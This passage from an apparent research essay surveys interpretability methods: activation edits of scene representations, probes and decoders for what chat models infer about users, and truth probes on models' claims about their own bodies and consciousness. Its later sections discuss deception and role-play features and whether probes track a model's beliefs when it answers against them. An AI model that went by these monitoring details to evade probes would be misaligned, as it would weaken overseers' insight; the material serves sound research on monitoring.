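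Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the edit changes 90 per cent of the direct answers and 20 per cent of the derived answers to the ones that fit the swapped room. A random vector of the same size does this for 4 and 5 per cent, and rewriting the description does it for 98 and 95 per cent. The share of the possible effect that the edit achieved is

(edit − random vector) / (rewritten text − random vector)

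For the direct answers, this is (90 − 4) / (98 − 4), or 0.91. For the derived answers, it is (20 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 0.17. At most 20 of every 90 rooms whose direct answer changed also had a changed derived answer, so it would be wrong to report that the edit had moved the bed.

Such a result wouldn't prove that the network has no scene model, because the edit might have changed the record used to answer "which side?" but not the one used for turns. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that spatial features in language models are largely specific to the task, with little overlap between those for relations, orientation and coordinates.

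The edit could also be in the wrong place. Oh and Demberg copied activations at the full stop after an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes, and this affected only one box. Copying activations just before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect across all the boxes. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), blocking the final token from reading the queried object in layers 11 to 16 cut a model's accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent. Experiments like this can help a researcher find where to edit, as long as the reported results come from rooms that weren't used to find the location.

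### Controls

The first control is a random vector of the same length as the edit. Any large enough change can damage an answer, and with only two options, damage can look like a successful swap. One random vector might be unusually harmless, so the researcher should try several. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) subtracts the largest average effect among its random controls, which is stricter than subtracting their mean.

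Random vectors are a weak control on their own, because a network may respond to any vector that resembles something it normally computes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that a Llama model responded mainly to the steering vector for its task, while a Qwen model responded to several structured vectors of the same size. The second control should therefore be a meaningful vector of equal size, such as one calculated as before but with the left and right labels shuffled, or the vector that changes a bed from blue to green.

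The researcher should also compare the length of the bed vector with the size of the difference between the activations for the original and rewritten descriptions. In the same study, the steering vectors that changed a task were 77 times as long in one model, and 26 times as long in the other, as the median difference between the activations the model produced naturally with and without the correct examples. Edits that large can work without recreating anything the network normally does. The researcher could also avoid estimating a vector by exchanging the stored activations of the two pieces of furniture, as *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) does with two tokens in its own prompts.

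The third control is to check that each edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Swapping the bed and the bookcase in the activations should not change the model's answers about the door or the colour of the curtains, and changing the colour of the curtains should not change its answer about which side the bed is on. If the swap also changes the answer about the door, the edit has altered more than the two objects, and an apparently correct answer about the bed is much weaker evidence of an internal scene.

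A control from *Context Is King* (2026) tests whether an edit has to be made at the right object's token. The researchers copied one item's activations over another's, then repeated the copy one token away. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the misplaced copy still changed the answer. By just under halfway through the network, only a copy at the item's own token did. For the bedroom, the researcher could add the bed's vector at a neighbouring word. If this changes the answer just as often, the edit isn't specific to the bed.

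### Published tests of derived answers

None of these studies changed a model's internal representation of where the furniture is in a described room and then tested its answers after the user turned round. Several tested parts of the idea, and the closest on binding is Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). Its passages said, for example, that one person lived in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA models attach a kind of marker to each name and a matching one to the country that goes with it. They swapped the markers on the names by adding the average difference between the two markers to the model's representation of one name and subtracting it from that of the other.

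In the main task, the model had to name the city where one of the two people lived, which took a small inference, such as from France to Paris. A harder version listed the colour that the resident of each of several cities liked, and the model had to name the colour one of the two people liked. This required going from the person to the country, then to the capital, and then to the colour.

| Edit | Which city? | Which colour? |
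|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 73–79% |
| Swap the markers on the names | 0–1% | 24–26% |
| Swap the markers on the countries | 0–3% | 25–28% |
| Swap both | 97–99% | 71–77% |

*Share of answers that fit the original passage, from Feng and Steinhardt. Ranges cover the two people. The models were LLaMA-30B for cities and LLaMA-65B for colours.*

Swapping both sets of markers restored the original pairs, and accuracy recovered as predicted. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the city task.

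An accuracy of 25 per cent on the colours is a good result here. Feng and Steinhardt compared only the two people's answers, so the model chose the other person's colour 75 per cent of the time. Without an edit, it chose the right colour 73 to 79 per cent of the time. The model therefore reasoned about as well from the swapped pairs as from the original ones, as we would expect if the edit had swapped the bed and the bookcase.

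However, the extra steps involved stored facts and a list in the question, not directions, so a network could pass this test with a table of who lives where. The markers also aren't universal, since a related chat model attached each label directly to its option in a multiple-choice task.

*Context Is King* comes a little closer to testing a layout. Its researchers used prompts that put items in an order, replaced one item's activations with another's, and checked whether the model named the item after the replacement in that order. They conclude that the model reads both the starting item and the number of steps from the order set by the prompt. An order has only one dimension, but finding the next item is more like working out where the bed is after a turn than repeating a stated fact is.

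Shih and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of abstract moves and write down the state after each one. In one version, the eight states behave like the eight ways of turning and flipping a square, so the order of the moves matters. The researchers changed part of the current state in the model's activations, left the written state as it was, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state or the written one.

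A Qwen model gave the next state that followed from the edited one in 91 per cent of cases in this version and 80 per cent in another with different rules, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edited state but changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also copied in activations from a run whose next state conflicted with the current move. In the lower-scoring version, the model still followed the current move 80 per cent of the time, which it could not have done if the edit had merely supplied an answer.

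This is the clearest published example of a network working from an edited state. But the researchers had trained these models to write out the state at every step, which most users' conversations about bedrooms don't involve. The result illustrates what positive evidence would look like, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary chat models would behave the same way.

The same study shows why checking only the direct answer isn't enough. A standard steering method produced the intended next state 64 per cent of the time, not far below the 80 per cent for editing the state itself. Yet at most 13 per cent of the steering vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the part of the activations that held the state. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might have turned the vector into a change of state, but the output alone could not have distinguished the two methods.

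An edit can change the direct answer as intended but leave the derived answer wrong. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) edited Mamba models, which carry a compressed memory from token to token instead of looking back at all the earlier ones. The researchers replaced Einstein with Newton in the activations of models asked for the person's first name. The correct answer was now "Isaac", but with one steering method the models often answered "Newton". On Mamba-3, editing only the memory gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well gave it in none. In the bedroom example, the equivalent mistake would be to answer "left" after the edit even when the user has turned to face the door.

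## What the model infers about the user

Most users never tell a chat model their age or job, let alone which room they are in, but they give clues. Someone who asks how to get crayon off a wall probably lives with a small child. Research on user models, a chat model's internal records of what it infers from these clues, has mostly been about who the user is. This is partly because participants can report their age or gender in a survey, while researchers can't easily check where they were sitting.

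### Role-played users

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal model of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They designed a panel beside the conversation to show people what the chatbot assumed about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and to let them correct those assumptions.

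To train probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, researchers needed conversations labelled with these user attributes. Suitable real ones were hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900. A typical request was for a conversation with a male user that reflected his gender. GPT-4 then classified the users from the conversations, and its answers matched the labels for 88 per cent of ages, 93 per cent of genders and 95 per cent of socioeconomic groups. It couldn't determine education unless the user stated it.

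After the user's last message, Chen and colleagues added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the same words for another attribute. They trained linear probes on the activations at the final token. Each probe estimates the probability that the user belongs to one group:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x stands for the activations, θ stands for the probe's learned weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. They called these reading probes. They also trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, without the added words, because the model uses those activations to begin its answer.

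| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Control probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

*Results from Chen and colleagues, 2024. Accuracy is for the best layer.*

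Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. I don't think it shows that. The added words are the same for every user, so the final token starts with no information about the conversation and gets it only from earlier tokens, layer by layer. Accuracy would rise even if the token gained only a rough list of the user's words.

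Garg's reanalysis in October 2026 showed how much those words reveal. A classifier that only counted short sequences in the text scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Every reading probe's accuracy was within the margin of error of this baseline, and every control probe scored below the baseline's best estimate. The classifier scored just as high when it was given only the user's side of the conversation.

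The models that wrote these conversations were told to make the user's attribute apparent, so we can't tell from the probes' scores whether the probed model has an internal model of the user.

A harder split of the same data would be more informative. When Garg trained the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, presumably because the two models use different words to portray a teenager. If a probe scored 0.95 on that split where the word classifier scored 0.76, it would close (0.95 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 79 per cent, of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and perfect accuracy.

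### What the steering still shows

The reanalysis covers only what the probes can read. Chen and colleagues also steered the model by adding the probes' weights to the activations in ten of its layers while it answered questions such as how to style hair for a formal event. For each of 30 questions per attribute, they generated one answer steered towards, say, an adolescent and another towards an older adult, and asked GPT-4 to tell which was which.

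Guessing would succeed half the time. The lowest success rate was 0.80, or 24 out of 30, and guessing would do that well in only about one of every 1,400 sets of 30. So these directions in the activations affect the advice the model gives.

In the most interesting example, LLaMa2Chat was asked how to get to Hawaii and first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A push towards a particular word doesn't easily explain this, since neither "poor" nor "cheap" answers the question. In that respect, the claim resembles the derived answers about the bed.

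However, the researchers added the user's status to the activations themselves. Their result shows that the model associates kinds of user with kinds of answer and that adding a vector can trigger the association, but not that the model would have recorded an ordinary user's status on its own. The vector might also represent something like budget travel, which probably comes up often in conversations written for poor users. A better test would start with a user who has hinted at being short of money, remove the vector's direction from the activations, and check whether the model goes back to mentioning direct flights.

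The control probes were worse at reading all four attributes but better at steering them. The direction that best sorts conversations by the user's age, for example, differs from the one that most affects how the model answers.

### Miso soup and K-pop

In Chen and colleagues' data, users mostly revealed themselves through stereotypes chosen by the model that wrote the conversation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates to measure the effect of stereotypes separately. The simulated user first either stated an age, gender, race or economic status or just gave a greeting, then made six requests about things like food and hobbies. Some requests mentioned neutral items, such as bread, and others items that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup or beer.

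They trained their probes only on the introductions, including plain greetings, which they labelled "no information". This makes the test much fairer. A word counter trained on "I am Asian" would have no reason to connect miso soup with the label "Asian". (It might still score slightly above chance, because the conversations include the model's replies, and a reply could recommend other Asian dishes.)

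The probe on Gemma 2 9B labelled the user Asian 7.4 per cent of the time in neutral conversations and 98.8 per cent of the time after six stereotypically Asian items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. The probes weren't entirely reliable, since those for Llama and Gemma drifted towards labelling the user a child even in neutral conversations. But such drift is unlikely to explain a change as large as Gemma's.

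Direct questions rarely revealed these inferences. When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes could override what the user had said. When white and non-binary users stated their group and then mentioned interests associated with another one, Gemma's probe chose the stereotyped group 56 to 74 per cent of the time and the stated group only 24 to 39 per cent. This happened less often with Llama, but its probe still assigned some users the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations. A model would make a similar mistake about surroundings if a user said they were at the kitchen table and it inferred they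 were in an office because they asked about monitors.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the clash by steering the models towards the group the user had stated, which made that group the most likely one in over 77 per cent of conversations. When the user hadn't stated a group, they steered towards "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to questions like the one about the festival. The probe had learned "no information" from greetings, so its direction may partly represent the start of a conversation rather than a lack of knowledge about the user.

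### Real conversations are much harder

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with people who had reported their own demographics. One of their two collections, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to pick the user's group in each of seven demographic categories, and switched off its written reasoning to save money.

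| Category | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

*Scores out of 100 (micro-averaged F1), from Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026.*

Kimi beat the simple guess in only two categories. Probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, usually did slightly better than guessing in some later layers. When there were only two equally common groups, the best scores were around 70 out of 100.

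I think the near-perfect scores on role-played conversations were mostly due to the artificial data. But low scores on real conversations don't show that models have no user model. A few messages about abortion law may not reveal someone's marital status, even to a very good reader. In Garg's terms, the ceiling may be low, and without an estimate of it we can't tell how much of the available information the models missed. Stronger models, or Kimi with reasoning switched on, might also do better.

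Another of the study's experiments is more relevant to a user's surroundings. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about topics such as salaries and medical symptoms to the end of the conversations, to see whether the advice depended on who the user was. The advice differed very little between demographic groups. The largest significant gap in recommended salary was about $880 a year, while recommendations for individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than demographics did. Recommended salaries were higher for people who had discussed luxury travel and lower for those who had discussed looking for a job.

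They also compared pairs of users directly. Gemma's salary recommendations differed by these amounts on average:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $170 to $190 to the difference, while changing the group added at most $25. A model can therefore appear to tailor its advice to the person when it is mostly reacting to the earlier conversation. Similarly, a model that has just been discussing recipes might suggest stretching against the kitchen counter without any record of where the user is.

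The topic is hard to separate completely from the user, though. Someone planning a luxury holiday probably has money, so the higher salaries could reflect an inference about the user's wealth. This study could not measure that inference because neither collection recorded income.

### Measuring beliefs by what the model does

A language model can be wrong about a user, so a probe for what the model infers is better tested against the model's own answers than against the user's real gender. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research lab Transluce, used what it called revealed beliefs, which are the assumptions about the user that the model's answers imply. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as someone who lives in Japan.

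To measure a revealed belief, they generated several answers and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge which value of the attribute each answer assumed. Averaging the judgements gave a probability p(a) for each value a. They kept an example for training only if the intended value was the most probable one and also passed this test:

p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01

where p₀(a) is the probability when the model knows nothing about the user. This baseline is necessary because models have defaults. Without other information, they tend to assume that the user is in the United States. When asked for a third-person story about the user, Llama 3.1 almost always made the character a woman.

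Choi and colleagues trained decoders instead of probes. Each decoder was a copy of Llama 3.1 that received another copy's activations and answered questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers might ask a decoder, for example, what nationality the model had inferred for the user. The training data covered 74 kinds of attribute, and the researchers held back six others, including gender and geographic region, for testing.

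The three sets of test data tested quite different abilities. In the first, the system prompt stated a fact about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month, and the user then asked how many calories to eat. The decoder received only the activations from the user's question. Success on this set shows that the model carries stated facts forward to later words, but requires it to infer very little. In the second set, users gave stereotypical cues, such as saying they needed a bowl of kimchi stew to start the day. The third set consisted of real PRISM conversations.

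On the real conversations, the decoder for the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters) identified the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73 per cent of the time. It also matched that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders did. This suggests that the decoder was reading the model's guesses, including the wrong ones, and not just detecting users' actual genders.

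Another possible explanation is that the decoder guesses the user's gender itself. It is a language model and receives activations from every token of the user's message, so it could recover much of the wording and guess from that. Because it began as a copy of the model it was reading, its guesses would also tend to match that model's guesses more often than they matched the truth. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, 2025) limits this risk by making the decoder work from a small set of active concepts instead of the full activations, and reports that such decoders can still identify user attributes accurately.

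Editing the activations is a better check of whether the model uses what a decoder reads. Choi and colleagues adjusted them in small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and then checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. The behaviour usually changed when the decoder read every layer, but it changed far less when the decoder read only a middle layer. The two decoders had read attributes about equally well, so reading accuracy alone could not have shown which one had found something the model used.

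### Neurons for France

A second kind of edit started from the network's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed a way to find the neurons that contribute most to an answer. Roughly, they score each neuron by

score = v × ∂m/∂v

where v is the neuron's activity and m measures how strongly the model favours its top answers. They calculate the gradient in a simplified version of the network that behaves like the original on that one input.

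In one study, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found separate groups of neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states, so the unspoken step from Dallas to Texas was helping to produce the answer. A user model would need a similar unspoken step, for example from kimchi stew to South Korea and then to the right emergency number. The researchers' other case studies extend the method to user modelling.

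Choi and colleagues used this method to find neurons behind the model's guesses about a user's country: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They raised the activity of one group while the model processed the user's message, then had the model fill in a made-up encyclopaedia entry about the user. Stronger edits made the model more likely to enter that group's country. The decoder's readings changed correspondingly, although the researchers had never trained it on such edits.

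This is the best evidence in these studies that a decoder tracks an internal state that affects the model's answers about the user. Its main weakness, as in the bedroom example, is that the measured answer was the country's name, so the neurons might simply have made the word "France" more likely. The evidence would be more convincing if the same edit made the model quote exchange rates in euros or send the user to a French licensing office. The edits were also set relative to levels that each neuron reaches only about once in ten million cases, so the strongest edits may not resemble anything that happens in a normal conversation.

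### Turning activations into text

Probes need a list of possible answers, and decoders need a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method from Anthropic that needs neither. It trains two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. If ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average vector, the share of variation it captures is

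1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Training both copies on summaries of ordinary text brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training, which rewarded descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description could in principle mention that the user seems to be in bed, even if no researcher had thought to look for that. The descriptions include traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the context implies them, and they became more informative with training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on the same tests.

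The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes, and claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, were right more often than specific details. A single reference to a bedside lamp would therefore be weak evidence that the model had inferred one, but repeated references to the user being at home would be worth investigating.

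### The replies in Russian

The method's most relevant case involves a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model had tentatively inferred that the user's first language was Russian.

The word "vodka" didn't cause the model to answer in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

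This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Training on such pairs would reward a network for guessing the original language from any traces of it left in the translation.

It is less certain that this involved a belief about the user. The counts show that the network represented Russian early, but they covered only the names of languages. The network could have represented "this reply will be in Russian" without representing "this person is Russian", and the faulty data rewarded only a correct guess about the reply. The model that wrote the descriptions might then have added the story about a non-native speaker, since that is a natural way to explain the same information.

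A revealed-belief test could help separate these possibilities. The researchers could copy the conversation up to the same point, ask the model which public holidays the user should plan around, and require an answer in English. If it named Russian holidays, that would suggest the guess was about the user and not only the reply. The researchers could also change "the user is Russian" to "the user is Korean" in the description, leaving any mention of the reply's language alone, and use the reconstructed vectors to steer the model. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model this way after changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description, which made it more likely to give an odd number, as the user had asked.

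### From a person to a place

These studies come closest to a user's surroundings when they look at country and region. In Choi and colleagues' opening example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. The example illustrates a revealed belief well, but mentioning the Eiffel Tower is weak evidence of where someone is, because people all over the world mention it.

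Information about surroundings can reach a model in several ways, and a test has to keep them apart.

| Source of the information | Example | What the model does | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or saved memory | A saved note mentions a home office | Uses a supplied fact | The model copied the note |
| A cue in the message | "I'll lose signal in the tunnel" | Infers a train or car | The words or topic alone produced the answer |
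| A stereotype | The user asks about a Python error | Assumes a desk with two monitors | The model assumes this for everyone |

Answers based on the first source can easily be mistaken for inference. If a chat product adds the date, the time or an approximate location to the system prompt, the model can wish the user a good evening without inferring anything. Similarly, Claude may have needed only its saved memory to write about Nicholls's father. The third source can produce correct answers by luck, because many people who ask about Python errors are sitting at desks.

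Language models can infer a lot about an author from text alone. *Language Models Model Us* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo accurately inferred demographic facts about people from their essays. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues in which language models came close to human performance on a similar task with social media posts. They also cite work by Lermen and colleagues on identifying anonymous people online. Essays and posts may reveal more about their authors than a short request for advice does, which would help explain why the results for real chats were much worse.

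Studies of this kind usually ask the model to make the inference, so they show what it can work out when asked but not what it records about a user who only wants help with an email. The model may also recognise the writer. If it recognises a well-known blogger's style and has learned that the blogger lives in Berlin, it can name the right city without using any cue about the blogger's present surroundings, and it will be wrong if the blogger is on holiday elsewhere. Testers should therefore use writers whose work is unlikely to be in the training data.

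None of these studies reports using a model's activations to identify the room a user is in when the user hasn't mentioned it. They also don't report results for the user's device, the time of day or whether anyone else is present. The evidence that models form beliefs about who the user is therefore doesn't establish that they form beliefs about where the user is.

### A test for an unstated room

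The methods would carry over fairly easily. A researcher could collect messages from people who record where they are as they write, and remove any that name the place. Someone who writes "Typing with one thumb, the other hand's on the strap" is probably standing on a bus or train, and someone who writes "Keeping the screen dim so I don't wake him" is probably in a bedroom. People should also guess where each writer is, because their accuracy roughly shows how much the messages reveal. If five careful readers can't tell, a low probe score would mean very little.

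A researcher could train the probe on messages that state the user's location and test it on messages that only hint at it, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with race and gender. A word classifier trained and tested in the same way would provide a baseline. The researcher should also include messages about one place written from another, such as a question about train tickets from someone in bed. If the probe places that person on a train, it is detecting the topic rather than the user's location.

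To measure the model's revealed belief, the researcher could add a question that doesn't mention the place, such as "What's a stretch I can do right now?" Someone holding a strap on a bus or train can do calf raises but can't lie down. The researcher would also have to compare the answers with those the model gives when the message has no cues, because it may suggest calf raises to everyone.

Finally, the researcher could steer the model from "bus" to "bedroom" and see whether it changes the stretch it suggests and other answers that depend on the place, such as whether to take a phone call. The researcher should take each reading both before and after the question about stretching, because a chat model may work out where the user is only when a question makes that useful. Similarly, models that moved objects between containers often kept only the information they needed for the next move.

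## Testing whether the model represents an invented room as real

Finding a complete floor plan in a chat model's activations while it described a bedroom as its own would not show that the model represents the bedroom as real. The model might still represent it as part of a story, as a false claim, or as the home of a character it is playing.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, use four criteria from the philosophical literature for treating an internal state as a belief. The state should be accurate on subjects the model knows about, consistent when the question is reworded, present across different subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. If a model claims to have a desk, these criteria suggest asking about the desk in several ways, including after the conversation has moved to another topic.

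| How the network represents the desk | Answer to "Do you really have a desk?" | Internal reading of "the assistant has a desk" | After the story or role ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a story | No | False | Still false |
| A claim it represents as false | Yes | False | Still false |
| A character's desk | Yes, in character | Possibly true | False |
| A real desk | Yes | True | Still true, and affects later decisions |
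| Common phrasing only | Varies | No clear reading | No effect |

### Probes for true and false statements

A truth probe is a linear probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. Here too, the wording of a statement can reveal the answer. In October 2026, Garg compared truth probes published by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with classifiers that used only the text. The text classifiers were near chance on most datasets but scored 0.97 to 0.99 on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. A high probe score on those statements is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

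Training on one kind of statement and testing on another is a much better test, because clues in the wording rarely carry over.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text alone | Truth probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Locations of cities, with and without "not" | Translations containing "not" | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |

*Accuracy across unlike datasets, from Garg. Chance is about 0.50.*

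In the first row, the probes recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent, of the range above the text baseline. This is good evidence that the activations differ between true and false statements in a way that isn't tied to particular words.

Claims about city locations are still very different from an assistant's claim to have a desk. Whether Paris is in France doesn't depend on who is speaking, but "I have a desk" is true of many people who write it and false of every chat model. A probe might classify the sentence as true because it is usually true when people write it. The researcher should therefore also test "The language model in this conversation has a desk", which would be false whoever wrote it.

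### Claims about the speaker's own senses

Kaiser and Enderby came closest to using truth probes on a model's claims about its own body. They asked open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families about consciousness, emotions and the senses, with versions of each question about "you", language models in general and humans. They trained the probes on similar questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises.

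A probe like this might only detect whether the model is about to say "yes". To prevent that, they included training examples in which the system prompt told the model always to answer "yes" or always to answer "no". This worked for a logistic regression probe. When they told Qwen3-32B to answer "yes" to everything, it said that it was sentient, but the probe's probability that this was true stayed below 0.25. The same training failed for a simpler probe, based on the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" questions. Its probability jumped from about 0.15 to 0.79, mostly following the model's answer.

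On general questions about consciousness, the models answered that humans were conscious and they themselves were not. The logistic regression probe's results mostly matched those answers, but the results for the senses were much stranger.

| Model | "You": model's answer | "You": probe | "Language models": model's answer | "Language models": probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
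| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

*Average probability of "yes" to 49 questions about senses other than sight, from Kaiser and Enderby.*

GPT-OSS's written reasoning suggests that it misunderstood the questions, which may be why it often appears to represent itself as able to hear or feel. On a question about whether it could feel someone touching it, both its answer and the probe gave "yes" a probability of 1.00, but in its reasoning it wrote that humans have a sense of touch. Qwen made similar mistakes. Llama 3.1 has no written reasoning to check, but its answers show the same large gap between questions about "you" and questions about "language models".

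The same misunderstanding could easily affect "Is there a lamp on your desk?", since conversations with chat models are often about the user's belongings. Kaiser and Enderby don't report asking about rooms or possessions, so nobody has yet shown what a truth probe would output for a model's claim that it has a desk.

### What counts as true during a role

A probe that works at the start of a conversation may also stop working later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B using general questions. Like Kaiser and Enderby, they included examples in which the model had to give wrong answers, this time because the user had declared it "opposite day". They then measured how clearly the probe separated the right answer to each question from the wrong one:

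margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer, and a negative margin means that the probe favours the wrong answers.

They replayed a conversation in which a chat model talks about being conscious. By the end, the margin had become negative for questions about consciousness, such as whether the model experiences qualia (the felt qualities of experience), but it stayed positive for basic science. The same happened with a conversation about chakras in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. Gemma's answers changed too, with its accuracy on the chakra questions falling from 78 per cent to zero.

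In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings switched as Gemma took each side in turn. Lampinen and colleagues take the switching as evidence of role-play, and it would be odd to say that Gemma changed its mind with every message.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations. The readings barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and they moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name.

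If rooms work the same way, "the assistant has a desk" might read as true while the model plays someone with a desk, and as false after it writes a story about such a person. A "true" reading during the conversation would then not show whether the model represents the desk as real or only as part of a character. To find out, the researcher would have to end the role and measure again. Lampinen and colleagues added a message asking the model to review its behaviour, followed by a reply in which it criticised its own claims. The readings for the chakra questions then moved substantially, but not completely, back towards the truth.

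It would also help to test statements that the desk makes less likely, such as "the assistant is a computer program with no body". If that statement and "the assistant has a desk" both read as true, the network hasn't fitted the desk into a consistent picture of itself. Gemma correctly answered 90 per cent of questions about what kind of system it was in an empty conversation, 87 per cent after the conversation about consciousness and 63 per cent after the one about chakras.

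### Suppressing deception and role-play

Steering is another way to test whether a claim is an act. Berg and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.3 70B in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and chose six features whose labels mentioned things like tactical deception or playing a character.

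The researchers first had the model focus on its own focusing. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly, while they suppressed or amplified a random set of two to four of the features. It said "yes" in 96 per cent of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16 per cent of 50 with them amplified.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were only acting conscious, amplifying the role-play features should have made it claim consciousness more often, not less. They suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it gives its usual denials. The same steering also changed the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. That comparison doesn't show that suppression made the model more truthful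 than normal, since amplification could have made it less truthful.

A more serious objection is that adding a vector can change a model's yes-or-no answers whatever the question. *Introspection or entropy?* traces the size of this shift in 14 open-weight models to how confident the model already was in "yes" or "no". Berg and colleagues ran controls in which the model wrote about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness or answered the question without a preceding task. Steering produced no claims of experience in any of them. But if Llama was already very confident in "no" after those prompts, a general shift towards "yes" might not have been enough to change its answer.

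A useful extra control would be to give Llama the same instruction to focus on focusing and then ask, "Are you sitting at a desk at this moment?" If suppression also made Llama answer "yes," its claims of consciousness would look much less like honesty.

Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the steering changes what the model represents as true instead of stopping it from lying. When they used a similar self-focusing prompt without steering, Qwen's average probability of saying it was sentient rose from 0.05 to 0.31, but the truth probe's average reading fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Most of the rise came from a few questions, such as whether it could attend to its own mental states.

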